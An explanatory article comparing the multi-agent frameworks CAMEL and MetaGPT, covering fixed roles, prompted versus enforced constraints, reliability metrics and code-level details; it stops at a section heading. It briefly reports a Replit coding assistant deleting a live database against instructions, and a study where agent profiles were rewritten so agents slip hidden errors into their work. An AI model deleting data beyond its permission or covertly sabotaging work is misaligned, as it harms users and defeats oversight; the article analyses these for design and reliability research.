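# Fixed Roles and Open-Ended Actions in Multi-Agent AI: CAMEL, MetaGPT and the Trade-offs in Predictability, Reliability and Flexibility

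## What does it mean to fix an agent's role or to leave its actions open?

A language-model agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop. On each pass, the model receives a description of the situation, produces a message or an action, and then receives the result. A multi-agent system joins several such agents so they can divide a task, check one another's work or discuss a problem. The designer must decide how much of the agents' behaviour to fix before a run begins and how much to leave to the agents during the run.

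Two systems from 2023 have served as reference points for that decision. *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud et al., 2023) pairs two agents in a conversation, one in the role of a user who wants something done and the other in the role of an assistant who does it. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge et al., 2023) models a small software company with a product manager, an architect, a project manager, an engineer and a quality-assurance (QA) engineer. Both systems define the roles in advance, but they differ a good deal in what else they specify.

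### Agents, roles and workflows

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes an agent as a model inside a control loop, with an interface, a record of the current state and a set of permissions. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, determines which actions are available, how results appear to the model and when the loop stops. A designer can therefore change an agent's behaviour considerably without changing the model.

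The action space is the set of things an agent can do at a given step. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) divides it into internal actions, which work on the agent's own memory, and external actions, which interact with the outside world, such as opening a website or writing to a person. Arguments about how much freedom agents should have mostly concern external actions. An action space is open-ended when it isn't limited to a short list of actions, as when an agent may write and run any code.

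A role is the job an agent holds, such as architect or tester, with its duties and sometimes its permitted actions. A fixed role is set before the run starts and does not change during it, but it need not be written by hand. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, distinguish profiles that designers write from those that a model generates and those that developers derive from existing data. For one CAMEL dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model propose 50 assistant roles and 50 user roles, then ran ten tasks for each pairing, which made 25,000 conversations. Each role was meant to stay the same throughout a conversation.

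A workflow is an order of steps and handoffs that the designer sets in advance. In a handoff, one agent passes work to the next, with whatever information is kept. The agent may hand over an artefact, which is a structured document that one agent produces for another, such as a requirements document or an interface design. Hong and colleagues use "standard operating procedure" (SOP) to mean a human work routine that they have written into roles, document formats and their order. A trace is the full record of messages and actions in one run.

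### Four things a designer can fix

The designer of a multi-agent software team can fix four things about a tester agent, each independently of the others. The designer can fix the agent's identity by telling the model that it is a tester, and the form of its messages by requiring, for example, a report with one entry per failed test. The designer can also fix the list of actions, so that the tester can run tests but cannot edit the code, and the order of steps, so that testing always follows programming.

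CAMEL fixes its two agents' identities, the form of their messages and whose turn it is to speak, but leaves the agents to work out which instructions the task needs and in what order. MetaGPT fixes more than CAMEL does, giving each role a profile, an output format, its own set of skills and a place in a sequence that runs from requirements to tests.

CAMEL does not give its agents a list of actions. In its basic set-up, neither agent has tools, and each can only write the next message. By one count, that is the smallest action space possible. But the content of the messages is open, since the agent in the user's role may ask for anything it thinks the task requires.

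Two papers classify CAMEL and MetaGPT differently, but both can be right because they sort by different properties. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, sorts by when an agent gets its role. It puts both systems under static role allocation, meaning that the roles are in place before the task begins. *MASTER* (Gan, Zhao et al., 2025), which proposes a new system and reviews earlier ones, sorts by whether the designer has laid down how agents join and communicate. It puts MetaGPT among "predefined" frameworks and CAMEL among "open" ones.

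Two other systems show that these properties are separate. For each task, AutoAgents generates new agents and AgentVerse recruits a team. Qi and colleagues class both as dynamic. Gan and colleagues class AgentVerse as open but AutoAgents as predefined, because its new agents always follow the same procedure. Combining the two classifications gives four categories, and each contains at least one system.

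| | Recruitment and communication predefined | Recruitment and communication open |
|---|---|---|
| Roles in place before the run | MetaGPT | CAMEL |
| Roles chosen for the task | AutoAgents | AgentVerse |

Still, "open" describes CAMEL only loosely, because its prompts prescribe the format of every message. The four-way description is more informative than either label.

### Prompted and enforced constraints

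Any of the four things can be fixed weakly, with a prompted constraint, or firmly, with an enforced one. A prompted constraint exists only in the agent's instructions, so the model can break it. An enforced constraint is built into the software, for example by withholding a tool or rejecting output in the wrong format, and nothing the model writes can override it.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents that handle shop orders and airline bookings using a policy document and a set of tools. The tools enforce some of the rules but not others. If an agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error and the payment does not go through. The airline's baggage allowance, which depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin class, appears only in the policy document. The agent itself enters the number of bags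 to charge for, and no check stops it from entering the wrong number.

Constraints written into a prompt sometimes fail. CAMEL's prompts include the line "Never flip roles!", but Li and colleagues still saw conversations in which the assistant began giving orders. They added a software rule that ends the chat when this happens, which limits the damage but does not prevent the role reversal. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a more damaging case, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

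Software can enforce a rule only if someone can write a check for it. It can confirm that a payment method belongs to a customer, but it is much harder to test whether the customer agreed to the purchase. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent could process a return without asking for confirmation and still get a full score from their automatic scoring. A role that a designer describes as fixed may therefore have parts that the software would not stop the model from breaking. In MetaGPT, the software makes an agent wait for the documents it depends on before starting work, but the goal and constraints in the agent's profile are text for the model to follow.

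### Predictability, reliability, flexibility and debuggability

Designers fix roles or actions in the hope of improving a system, and the possible improvements are easily confused. Predictability is how well one can tell in advance what steps a system will take and what form its output will have. Reliability is how often the system succeeds, including how often it succeeds in all of several repeated runs. Flexibility is how well it handles tasks or events its designer did not foresee. Debuggability is how easily a person can use the trace to find the step that caused a failure and then fix it.

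The vocabulary is not settled. Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" to mean how well an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success, and treat it as one part of reliability, alongside consistency, robustness and safety. An agent could score well on their measure of predictability while taking different steps each time it runs.

A pipeline of agents that always runs the same five steps, and whose architect always leaves out the security requirements, is highly predictable but unreliable on any task where security matters. A developer who reads two or three traces will probably spot the fault, though. One of the measures in Rabanser and colleagues also separates consistency from success. It scores the consistency of an agent's outcomes as (2p − 1)², where p is the probability that the agent succeeds on a task. The score is 0 when p is one half and 1 when p is either 1 or 0,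 so an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent.

An agent can also succeed without following a predictable path. *τ-bench* scores a run by comparing the final state of the database with the one correct state, so two runs can look things up in different orders and both pass. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied their order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that more capable models vary more between runs because they know more ways to solve a problem.

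Flexibility tends to conflict with predictability and reliability. Qi and colleagues argue that static roles reduce ambiguity and coordination effort but become a handicap when the task changes midway. They also note that when each agent's output feeds the next, the trace is easier to follow, which can help with finding errors, but an early mistake affects more of the later steps.

Comparisons between designs also need to be compute-matched, meaning that both systems can use the same amount of computation, measured for instance in samples or in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A team of five agents may generate more text and make more attempts than a single agent, so if computation isn't matched, a gain in reliability could come from the roles or from the extra work.

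### Succeeding several times running

A success rate from single runs can flatter a system. If a system succeeds on a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, it succeeds k times running with probability

p^k.

If runs are independent, a system that succeeds on 90% of single runs will succeed on eight in a row only about 43% of the time (0.9^8). To succeed on all eight 90% of the time, it would need a single-run success rate of about 98.7%.

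Yao and colleagues measured this with pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. To estimate it, they run each task n times and divide the number of ways to pick k successful runs by the number of ways to pick any k runs. With four runs and three successes, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for k = 2 is one half. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep one that works, but it is little use to an airline that handles each customer once.

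The formula p^k holds for a single task, but applying it to the average over a benchmark makes a system look less reliable than it is, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent always solved half of the tasks and never solved the other half, its success rate would be 50% for one run and still 50% for eight in a row. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of the retail tasks in *τ-bench* on one attempt and about 25% in all of eight attempts. The formula would predict about 2% (0.61^8).

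Recent models show the same pattern at a higher level. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use that gives no partial credit, reports an average success rate of 73.8% for the model Kimi-K3. The model succeeded at least once in three attempts on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%, compared with the 40% predicted by cubing the average. On more than a quarter of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

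Some of this variation comes from sampling, since a model normally draws each piece of text at random from a range of likely ones. Turning this randomness off is not enough to make runs identical. Rabanser and colleagues turned it off wherever the model allowed and still saw runs diverge, which they attributed to sources such as server load and rounding differences in the hardware's arithmetic.

### Counting the possible paths

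A rough measure of a system's predictability is the number of different action sequences it could take. With b choices at each of n steps, there are b^n sequences. Five roles in a fixed order, with one action each, allow only 1^5 = 1. If the same five roles may act in any order, once each, there are 120. An agent that picks freely among ten tools at each of ten steps has 10^10, or ten billion. A little flexibility need not add many sequences. If one step in a fixed sequence may be retried up to three times, there are only four possible sequences, and a tester could examine all of them.

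Real agents use only a tiny part of the range of action sequences open to them. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require several steps of research, and found an average of between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct action sequences per ten runs. Where an agent took at most two different paths, its accuracy was 82 to 87%; where it took four or more, accuracy was 41 to 65%, and the gap remained after controlling for the difficulty of the question. An agent may vary its path precisely because it does not know the answer, so the data do not show that forcing it onto one path would make it more accurate.

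Counting sequences also misses what happens inside each step. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) separates the order in which an agent calls its tools from the arguments it passes to them, and hypothesizes that the order is much more consistent. In a MetaGPT run, we can predict that the architect will produce an interface design after receiving the product manager's requirements, but not what the design will contain or whether it will be good. If an agent's only tool is a code interpreter, a run of ten steps has only one possible sequence of tool names, as in the most rigid pipeline, but each call can contain any program the model can write.

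## How does CAMEL keep two agents in their roles?

CAMEL relies mostly on written instructions. Before the conversation starts, each agent receives a long prompt that sets its role and the rules for writing messages. The software then alternates their turns and ends the conversation if certain things go wrong. Li and colleagues call their method inception prompting because people write prompts only at the start, and the two agents then prompt each other.

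### From an idea to a conversation

A session begins when a person supplies a rough idea and names two roles. In Li and colleagues' main example, the idea is to develop a trading bot for the stock market. The AI user, the agent that gives instructions, is a stock trader, and the AI assistant is a Python programmer. The person needs to know which two occupations could plausibly build the bot together, but not how to build it.

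Another agent, the task specifier, then turns the idea into a concrete task. Its prompt contains the idea, both role names, a word limit and an instruction to be creative and imaginative. For the trading bot, the task specifier proposed a program that monitors social media for positive or negative comments about a stock and trades on the results. Li and colleagues added this step because chat agents usually need a concrete task, and non-experts may find it hard to write one.

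The person in the example never mentioned social media; the task specifier added it. In *Source code for camel.societies.role_playing*, published by CAMEL-AI, the open-source organisation that maintains the framework, the specified task replaces the original idea. The trader and the programmer never see what the person first asked for, so neither can notice if the task specifier misread it.

The software then gives each agent its system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before any messages. In the 2023 experiments, both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the trader and the programmer differed only in their prompts and their places in the conversation.

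### The message loop

Let I(t) be the instruction at step t, S(t) the solution, and M(t) the history of all instruction–solution pairs up to that point. With U for the user agent and A for the assistant, each new step works like this:

I(t+1) = U(M(t))

S(t+1) = A(M(t), I(t+1))

M(t+1) = M(t) ∪ {(I(t+1), S(t+1))}

The user agent reads the history and writes an instruction. The assistant reads the same history and the new instruction, and writes a solution. The software adds the pair to the history and the loop repeats. The user agent needs something to reply to on its first turn, so the software opens the conversation with a ready-made request, under the assistant's name, for instructions one at a time.

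In the trading example, the trader's first instruction is to install the Python libraries needed for sentiment analysis and stock trading. The programmer replies with commands to install three libraries, for reading Twitter, analysing text and fetching data from Yahoo Finance. The trader then tells the programmer to import the libraries, and the programmer writes the code to do so. A real stock trader would probably not know that these steps were necessary, so the agent's instructions in this exchange reflect its role as instructor more than its role as trader.

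Without tools, the programmer doesn't install anything, yet the second instruction is written as if the commands had worked. The history contains only what the two agents wrote, so a wrong command can stay there without producing an error message.

Each agent also rereads the whole history on every turn, so long conversations are expensive. Li and colleagues note that the cost grows with the square of the conversation's length, so 40 messages cost roughly four times as much as 20.

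### Four faults and the clauses written against them

Li and colleagues saw four recurring faults in the conversations they generated:

- **Role flipping.** The assistant starts giving instructions, and the user agent follows them.
- **Repeated instructions.** The assistant restates the instruction instead of carrying it out.
- **Empty promises.** The assistant replies with something like "I will do something" and does nothing further. Li and colleagues call these flake replies.
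- **Endless loops.** The agents keep thanking each other or saying goodbye. In some cases they seemed to recognise that they were in a loop and still didn't get out of it.

Much of the wording in the system prompts addresses these faults. Each prompt calls the agent that receives it "you" and the other agent "I". The assistant's prompt begins by stating both roles, then forbids the assistant to switch roles or give instructions. The user agent's prompt says it must always give instructions and should not ask questions.

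Li and colleagues also consider it crucial that the assistant not ask questions, because a question can start a role reversal. But this means the assistant can't ask for missing information. A human programmer would probably want to know how much money the bot may risk before writing code that places trades, while CAMEL's assistant has to guess unless the user agent happens to mention it.

To prevent empty promises, the prompt requires the assistant to begin each reply with "Solution:" and to be specific, preferably with implementations and examples. Each reply must end with "Next request." to keep the conversation moving. Li and colleagues don't identify any single clause as preventing repeated instructions, but requiring a specific solution should discourage them too.

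To avoid endless loops, the user agent's prompt requires it to keep giving instructions until it judges the task complete, and then to reply with only a fixed end-of-task token. Without an agreed ending, two chat models can keep exchanging farewells indefinitely.

Another clause requires the assistant to decline any instruction it cannot carry out for physical, moral or legal reasons, or because it lacks the capability, and to explain why.

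Some of CAMEL's formatting is meant to produce training data rather than to keep the agents in their roles. The user agent must give each instruction either with an input that provides context or with the input marked as "None". Li and colleagues chose this structure because it matches the usual format of instruction-following training data, so each instruction and its solution could go straight into a dataset for fine-tuning other models.

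### Which limits does the software enforce?

The software in the 2023 experiments ended a conversation in any of five cases: the user agent gave no instruction for three rounds, the assistant gave an instruction, the user agent sent the end-of-task token, either agent reached the model's token limit, or the conversation reached 40 messages. A model could still break the role set in its prompt, and the first two rules ended the conversation when it did.

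| Limit | Kind of constraint | If a model breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The agents take turns | Enforced | The model cannot break it |
| The assistant does not instruct | Prompted, with an enforced stop | The conversation ends |
| The user agent keeps instructing | Prompted, with an enforced stop | The conversation ends after three rounds |
| Solutions are specific | Prompted | The conversation continues |
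| The assistant declines harmful requests | Prompted | The conversation continues |
| The user agent finishes only when the task is solved | Prompted | The conversation ends too early or runs on |
| The conversation stays within 40 messages and the token limit | Enforced | The model cannot break it |

Ending a bad conversation rather than repairing it makes sense for producing training data, where losing a few conversations out of 25,000 hardly matters. It is less useful to someone who wants a working trading bot, because the program is left unfinished.

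The end-of-task rule depends on the user agent's judgement, because the software checks for the token and doesn't test whether the bot works. The prompt requires the token to stand alone, but the sample program in CAMEL-AI's *Societies*, a page of the library's current documentation, looks for the token's text anywhere in the user agent's message. A message that named the token while promising to send it later would therefore end the session.

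The same page describes RolePlaying, the part of the library that runs these conversations, as free of role flipping and claims that every message follows "a system-enforced structure". The published code supports only part of this. It enforces the turn order by always calling the user agent first and the assistant second, but it passes their messages along without checking that the user agent's looks like an instruction or the assistant's like a solution.

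The sample program relies on the developer's loop to limit the number of rounds and search for the token, and it does not check for role reversal or missing instructions. A developer who copies it gets fewer enforced limits than the 2023 experiments had. CAMEL-AI also advises developers to watch for infinite loops.

How well an agent keeps to its prompted role depends partly on the model. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six systems, including CAMEL, by rewriting agents' profiles so that the agents would slip hidden errors into their work. With GPT-3.5, the sabotaged agents gradually lost track of that instruction and prioritized newer messages asking them to fix things, and performance fell by about 11%. Agents using the stronger GPT-4o followed the sabotaged profile more closely, and performance fell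 by about 18%.

The experiment didn't measure role flipping, and the researchers proposed the fading profile to explain a difference in scores. Still, that explanation fits what Li and colleagues saw with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which needed several reminders beginning with "Never forget" in its prompts. Better instruction-following should make a prompted role more stable, even if the role is badly written.

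Researchers still use much the same division of labour. *Understanding Conversational Patterns in Multi-agent Programming* (2026) pairs a programmer with a designer. A Python script controls the turns, routes the messages, enforces the stopping conditions and keeps a log. The roles exist only in system prompts, which stay in the message history throughout.

### Form and content

Anyone who knows CAMEL's rules can predict who will write the next message and roughly what form it will take, but not whether the trader's fifth instruction will be about limiting losses, designing a dashboard or storing passwords. The assistant may propose any library, trading strategy or amount of code, as long as it presents it as a solution.

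Only the clause about declining requests limits the content of what the assistant may offer, and it is imposed through the prompt. Two agents can keep perfectly to their roles and message formats while planning something harmful. Li and colleagues used role-playing to generate a "Misalignment" dataset, which simulates malicious applications of an autonomous agent system.

The main protection against real damage is that the agents have no tools in the basic set-up. The programmer agent can write code that would lose someone's savings, but a person would have to run it.

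### The critic agent

Li and colleagues also describe an optional critic, which can be a model or a person. On each turn, the agent produces several candidate messages, and the critic chooses one to add to the conversation. Li and colleagues compare this to tree search, a method that explores several possible continuations and follows the most promising one. In an example from CAMEL-AI's *Critic Agents and Tree Search*, a time traveller instructs an experimental physicist, with three candidates for each message.

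CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.agents.critic_agent* shows how the choice works when the critic is a model:

1. The software numbers the candidates and asks the critic to give a number first, followed by an explanation and comparison.
2. It takes the first whole number in the critic's reply as the choice.
3. If that number matches no candidate, it asks again.
4. After two invalid replies, it picks a candidate at random and issues a warning.

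This can go wrong when the critic doesn't answer in the expected format. If it writes "Of the 3 proposals, I prefer number 1", the software will select proposal 3. Since 3 is a valid option, the software won't ask again.

Unlike the turn-taking rules, a critic influences the content of the conversation, but only by choosing among the candidate messages it receives. The code doesn't let a model critic edit a candidate or reject all of them, so if all three are bad, one still goes forward. The software also keeps only the chosen message in the conversation, so it can't return to a rejected candidate if the choice turns out badly, whereas a fuller tree search could.

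In the code, the critic returns only the text of the candidate it picked, so its reasoning doesn't reach the other two agents. CAMEL-AI nevertheless describes that reasoning as extra context for them.

With three candidates per message, one round takes six candidate messages and at least two calls to the critic, while an ordinary round takes two messages. CAMEL-AI reports some improvement from the critic, but acknowledges that self-consistency remains a strong alternative for many tasks. This simpler method samples several answers to a question and takes the most common one, without using roles.

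### Roles and tools in the current library

CAMEL has since become a general library for building agents, and it still includes two-agent role-playing. According to CAMEL-AI's *Camel.societies.role playing*, the task specifier is on by default, while the critic and an optional planner are off. A developer can also replace either standard agent with one they have configured.

The larger change is in the agents' actions, because tools are now a standard feature. Li, in *Building AI Society with Agents*, already lists an embodied or tool-using agent as part of the 2023 work. In CAMEL-AI's *Camel.agents.chat agent*, an agent's role is a system message and its tools are a separate list, which is empty unless the developer fills it. The developer can add or remove tools later, limit how many times the agent calls the model in one step, and set a time limit for each tool.

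An agent's role and its tool list don't depend on each other. An agent with the title "stock trader" can't trade without a trading tool, and an agent whose prompt forbids it to edit files can still edit them if it has a tool for that.

How much the tool list restricts an agent depends on which tools it includes. The toolkits in CAMEL-AI's *Tools* include web search, calendars, email, payments, code execution and a terminal. An agent that can only search the web has a narrow action space. With a terminal, the Python programmer can actually install the libraries, read any error message and try again. It can also run almost any other command the computer allows, so the terminal alone makes its action space open-ended.

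The library can also organise larger teams, as CAMEL-AI's *Workforce* describes. One agent splits a task into subtasks, and a coordinator assigns each to a worker. A worker can be a single agent with its own tools or a role-playing pair, such as a solution architect instructing a software developer for up to five turns. If a subtask fails, the system can retry it, replan it or split it further. CAMEL-AI adds that the system can create new workers during a run when tasks fail repeatedly, so a team built with the current library may have roles that nobody wrote beforehand.

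## How does MetaGPT restrict each role to set actions?

MetaGPT gives each role a short list of actions, and the software controls when the role may take one. The model still writes every document and every line of code, but a role can't start early or take over another role's work. *Concepts*, a tutorial from DeepWisdom, the company that develops MetaGPT, compares this to car manufacturing, where one agent welds the parts and another installs the wiring. MetaGPT's package description summarizes the idea as "Code = SOP(Team)", meaning that a team of models produces a program by following a standard operating procedure.

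### The five roles

In the software company that Hong and colleagues describe, each role turns one kind of document into another:

- The Product Manager turns the user's request into a product requirements document (PRD).
- The Architect turns the PRD into a system design.
- The Project Manager divides the design into tasks.
- The Engineer writes the code for each task.
- The QA Engineer writes tests for the code.

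A role definition contains a name, a profile (in effect a job title), a goal, constraints and skills. For example, the Product Manager can search the web and the Engineer can run code.

alexanderwu (2023), in *engineer.py*, gives the source code for the Engineer. The name is the username of Chenglin Wu, who started the project, and the file includes changes up to December 2023, so it differs in places from the original paper. The Engineer's name is Alex. Its goal is to write elegant, readable, extensible and efficient code, and its constraints ask for modular code in a standard style. All of this is text for the model.

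The definition also includes two lists that the model cannot alter. The first contains the role's actions, and the Engineer's initially has only one, WriteCode. The second contains the types of message the role watches for. The simple tester in DeepWisdom's *MultiAgent 101* has one action, writing tests, and watches for one type of message, the coder's output. A developer can make the tester respond to code reviews as well by adding a second type to its list.

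### What an action contains

An action is a prepared request to the model, with code to handle the answer. In the August 2023 version of their paper, Hong and colleagues give it five parts. A prefix gives the model its role. A connection to the model sends the prompt, which includes a template for the document the role should write. An output schema defines the fields the answer must contain, and a parser uses it to extract those fields as structured data, which Hong and colleagues call the instruct content. A retry rule covers failed attempts.

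DeepWisdom's *breakpoint recovery*, a guide to restarting interrupted runs, lists an answer that the parser cannot read as one cause of interruption. MetaGPT therefore enforces its document formats, with the drawback that a formatting mistake can stop the whole run. CAMEL's software, by contrast, passes on an assistant's reply whether or not it begins with "Solution:".

The parser can check that a PRD has a list of user stories, but not that the stories describe what the user wants. In Hong and colleagues' demonstration, for example, the user asks for a Python program for drawing images, but the PRD describes a colour meter that reports the colour values under the mouse pointer. The Architect then designs the colour meter and adds that the requirement is clear. The finished program is a drawing app, so Hong and colleagues probably pasted in documents from another run. Both documents still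 have all the right headings, and a parser that checked only those would have accepted them.

### From one message to the next

The roles communicate through a shared message pool. One cycle works like this:

1. A role finishes an action and publishes the result to the pool. The message records which action produced it.
2. The software delivers the message to every role that subscribes to that type of action.
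3. A role that receives a message waits until it has all the documents it needs.
4. The role selects an action and carries it out.
5. The role publishes its own document, and the cycle starts again for the roles that subscribe to it.

The Architect, for example, subscribes to the Product Manager's output and doesn't need the QA Engineer's. Hong and colleagues introduced subscriptions so that roles wouldn't have to search through everything for the relevant parts. In CAMEL, both agents reread the whole conversation on every turn.

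The subscriptions also determine the order of work, so a developer can change the workflow without writing a central schedule. DeepWisdom's *Agent Communication* explains this with four agents. Agent A splits a request into ten subtasks, B carries them out, C compiles the results, and D reviews them and sends feedback to B. Because B subscribes to both A and D, agents B, C and D form a loop. The user in the example wants the loop to run three or four times, but subscriptions don't track the number of runs, so the developer needs to add a stopping rule.

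In the same example, MetaGPT's run ends when no agent has new messages to process, whereas a CAMEL conversation usually depends on the user agent to announce that the task is complete. Running out of messages doesn't mean that the program works, however.

### How the software picks the next action

How tightly MetaGPT restricts a role depends partly on who chooses its next action. DeepWisdom's *Think and Act* describes three methods:

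- **The model chooses.** By default, the model picks an action from the role's list, and the role carries it out. It does this once for each turn unless the developer allows more rounds.
- **The order is set.** The role performs all its actions in the order in which the developer listed them. DeepWisdom recommends this for a procedure whose steps are known in advance.
- **The model plans.** The model first drafts a plan and then follows it. The tutorial lists this method as not yet implemented.

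By default, MetaGPT lets the model choose only among actions that a developer has already written. If a role has just one action, the model has no choice.

In alexanderwu's code, the software selects the Engineer's action based on the type of the first new message, instead of using the default. If the message comes from WriteTasks, the Engineer writes code. If the message is the Engineer's own report that the code is written, the Engineer summarises the code. Most other types produce no action, so a message asking the Engineer to reconsider the design would have no effect.

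The model does influence the order at one point. After the summary, the software sends it the question "Does the above log indicate anything that needs to be done?" The model is instructed to answer NO, with a list, if tasks remain and YES if they don't, the reverse of how most people would answer. The software then searches the reply for "YES". If the model replies "YES, two functions are missing", the software will treat the code as finished and pass it to the QA Engineer.

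If the answer is NO, the Engineer sends itself a message and goes back to writing code. A setting is supposed to limit how often this happens, but the Engineer's file only checks whether the limit is zero. The counter never ends the loop, so another part of the program would have to stop it.

### Why documents replaced conversation

Hong and colleagues compare a chain of chatting agents to the game of telephone, in which a message changes a little each time someone passes it on. They also wanted to avoid idle conversation, and give the invented example of a product manager and an architect who greet each other and discuss lunch. CAMEL's agents did something similar when they kept thanking each other.

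A document's template prompts the model to cover things it might otherwise leave out, such as the interface between two files. The document also stays in the pool in its original form, so a later role can read what the Product Manager wrote without relying on the Architect's account of it.

The second advantage only helps if the later role receives the document. Hong and colleagues say that engineers often need to consult the PRD, and claim that the documents contain all the necessary information. In alexanderwu's code, however, the material prepared for each new code file contains only the system design, the task document and any existing version of the file, not the PRD. If the Architect leaves a requirement out of the design, the Engineer may not know it existed.

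The roles also can't ask each other questions. The PRD and the system design each have a section for anything unclear, whereas CAMEL's prompt tells its assistant not to ask questions at all. But no later MetaGPT action is meant to answer what a role writes in that section, and the model may not use it anyway. Given the request "create a snake game", the Product Manager wrote that there were no unclear points, although the user hadn't mentioned the controls, the difficulty or the type of device.

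### Building a 2048 game

2048 is a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid and merges equal ones. In the August 2023 version of their paper, Hong and colleagues follow the development of such a game through four roles, without the QA Engineer. The task in their test set is one sentence, "create a 2048 game for the web."

**WritePRD.** The Product Manager restates the request and adds product goals, user stories, an analysis of competing products and a list of requirements in order of priority. The model has to make up much of this, as the snake game's PRD from the same version shows. It compares five existing snake games and places them on a chart, giving Slither.io 0.78 for reach and 0.34 for engagement without citing a source. It gives responsive controls the highest priority and ranks a pause button lower.

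Once the Product Manager has published the PRD, the Architect has no action for editing it or sending it back. A poor choice of goals will therefore stay in the document unless a person steps in, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that users have difficulty interrupting an agent or choosing where a run should restart.

In the **WriteDesign** action, the Architect chooses the programming libraries, lists the files, and defines the data structures and interfaces, meaning the classes and functions the files use to work together. For the 2048 game, the finished program had three code files. The Project Manager receives the design as settled and can't replace it with a simpler one.

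In the **WriteTasks** action, the Project Manager turns the design into a list of files for the Engineer to write. In the August version, the Project Manager also draws the diagram of how the program's parts call one another. Hong and colleagues later gave that job to the Architect, so the division of labour between the two roles was partly a matter of convention.

In alexanderwu's version, the software creates one WriteCode action for each file on the task list. The model writes each file's contents, but the software supplies the filename. If the game needs a fourth file, the Engineer's model has no action for adding one, though it can put the extra code into an existing file. It can also write code that doesn't match the agreed interfaces, because the software doesn't compare the code with the design before saving it.

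A comment in the source code explains this step. The Engineer should be able to write each file without seeing the others if the design is clear enough, and if it can't, the design needs clearer definitions. According to the comment, the Engineer still needs the other code for now.

The software also rejects code that it can't connect to a design. If a user adds a source file with no matching design and task documents, the Engineer's code reports a file "from an unknown origin" and raises an error, whereas a human programmer would probably open the file and read it.

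In **WriteCodeReview**, the Engineer reviews its own file and can rewrite it before the software saves it. The same model writes and reviews the file, and this step is off by default in the December 2023 code. A review can correct the code but not the documents it is based on, so if the Architect has chosen an unsuitable library, the reviewer has to work around it.

Hong and colleagues write that the 2048 game ran without errors on the first attempt, but in their results they give the task only 2 points out of 3 and record one correction by hand. These accounts conflict unless they describe separate runs. The program lacked a line telling the web server what to do when someone opens the home page. The three documents came to 235 lines, more than the 198 lines of code, but neither they nor the review step prevented the mistake.

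### Writing, testing and repairing the code

Hong and colleagues noticed that their first implementations missed errors of this kind during review. They put this down to hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce plausible but false statements. A model that reviews code without running it can persuade itself that a faulty program works, so they added a loop in which the Engineer runs the code:

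1. The Engineer writes code based on the PRD and the system design.
2. It writes unit tests, which are short programs that each check one part of the code, and runs them.
3. If the tests pass, it moves on to the next task.
4. If a test fails, it compares the code with the earlier documents, repairs it and tests it again.
5. The loop ends when the tests pass or after three retries.

The error messages now come from running the program, not from another model's review. In Hong and colleagues' tests, the average number of manual corrections per project fell from 2.25 to 0.83 after they added the loop. The limit of three retries keeps the Engineer from working on one fault indefinitely, but the code may still be broken when the loop ends.

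Running a test file can also reveal errors in the tests themselves. In the drawing-app demonstration, the QA Engineer's test file looks professional and has helpful comments, but the line that should load the code under test is only a comment. Python would ignore that line, so the file as printed would fail before checking anything.

A mistake in the Engineer's understanding of the task is harder to catch, because the same model writes both the code and the tests. In the game 2048, a tile may merge only once in a move. If the model gets this rule wrong, it may write code that lets a tile merge twice and a test that expects the same result. The test will pass, and the loop will end without fixing the error.

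In alexanderwu's file for the Engineer, the Engineer relies on the summary and the YES-or-NO question, then passes the code to the QA Engineer. The file does not include the loop.

### Prompted and enforced limits in the two systems

MetaGPT uses prompts much as CAMEL does, to tell each model who it is and what good work looks like. The two systems differ mainly in how much the software controls after that.

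| Limit | CAMEL | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and goal | Prompted | Prompted |
| Who acts next | Enforced by alternating turns | Enforced by subscriptions |
| Form of the output | Prompted | Prompted, then enforced by a parser |
| Available actions | Enforced: each agent can only write messages | Enforced: each role has a list of actions |
| Quality of the content | Prompted | Prompted, with tests for the code |
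| End of the run | The user agent's judgement or a software limit | No role has new messages to process |

Both systems enforce limits on which actions are available, but MetaGPT's roles can also save files and run programs, not just write messages. Each role can take these additional actions only at certain points in the sequence.

As with any agent that can run code, the list of actions does little to limit what the Engineer's program can do once it runs. On an ordinary computer, the program can delete files or send data over the internet, as far as the user's account allows. To prevent this, the operator has to restrict the computer itself, for example by running the program in an isolated environment.

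Developers can also loosen the restrictions. A proposed addition to MetaGPT's documentation includes a setting that turns on the Product Manager's fixed procedure, which makes the procedure optional.

Hong and colleagues experimented with letting the roles change between projects. Before a new project, each agent reviewed the feedback from earlier projects and rewrote the constraints in its own prompt, which carried over to later projects. For example, an Engineer that kept forgetting to load a library could add a reminder to its prompt. But it could not change the format of the documents it received, so if the Architect's template had no place to list the libraries, the Engineer would have to keep relying on the reminder.

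## Did the roles improve results, or did the extra computation?

The 2023 papers on CAMEL and MetaGPT both reported large improvements over simpler ways of using a language model, but both systems also used more computation than the main methods they were compared with. A model usually does better when it reasons for longer or makes several attempts than when it answers once, whether or not it is given a role. Neither paper compared its system with a single agent given the same amount of computation.

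### CAMEL against a single answer

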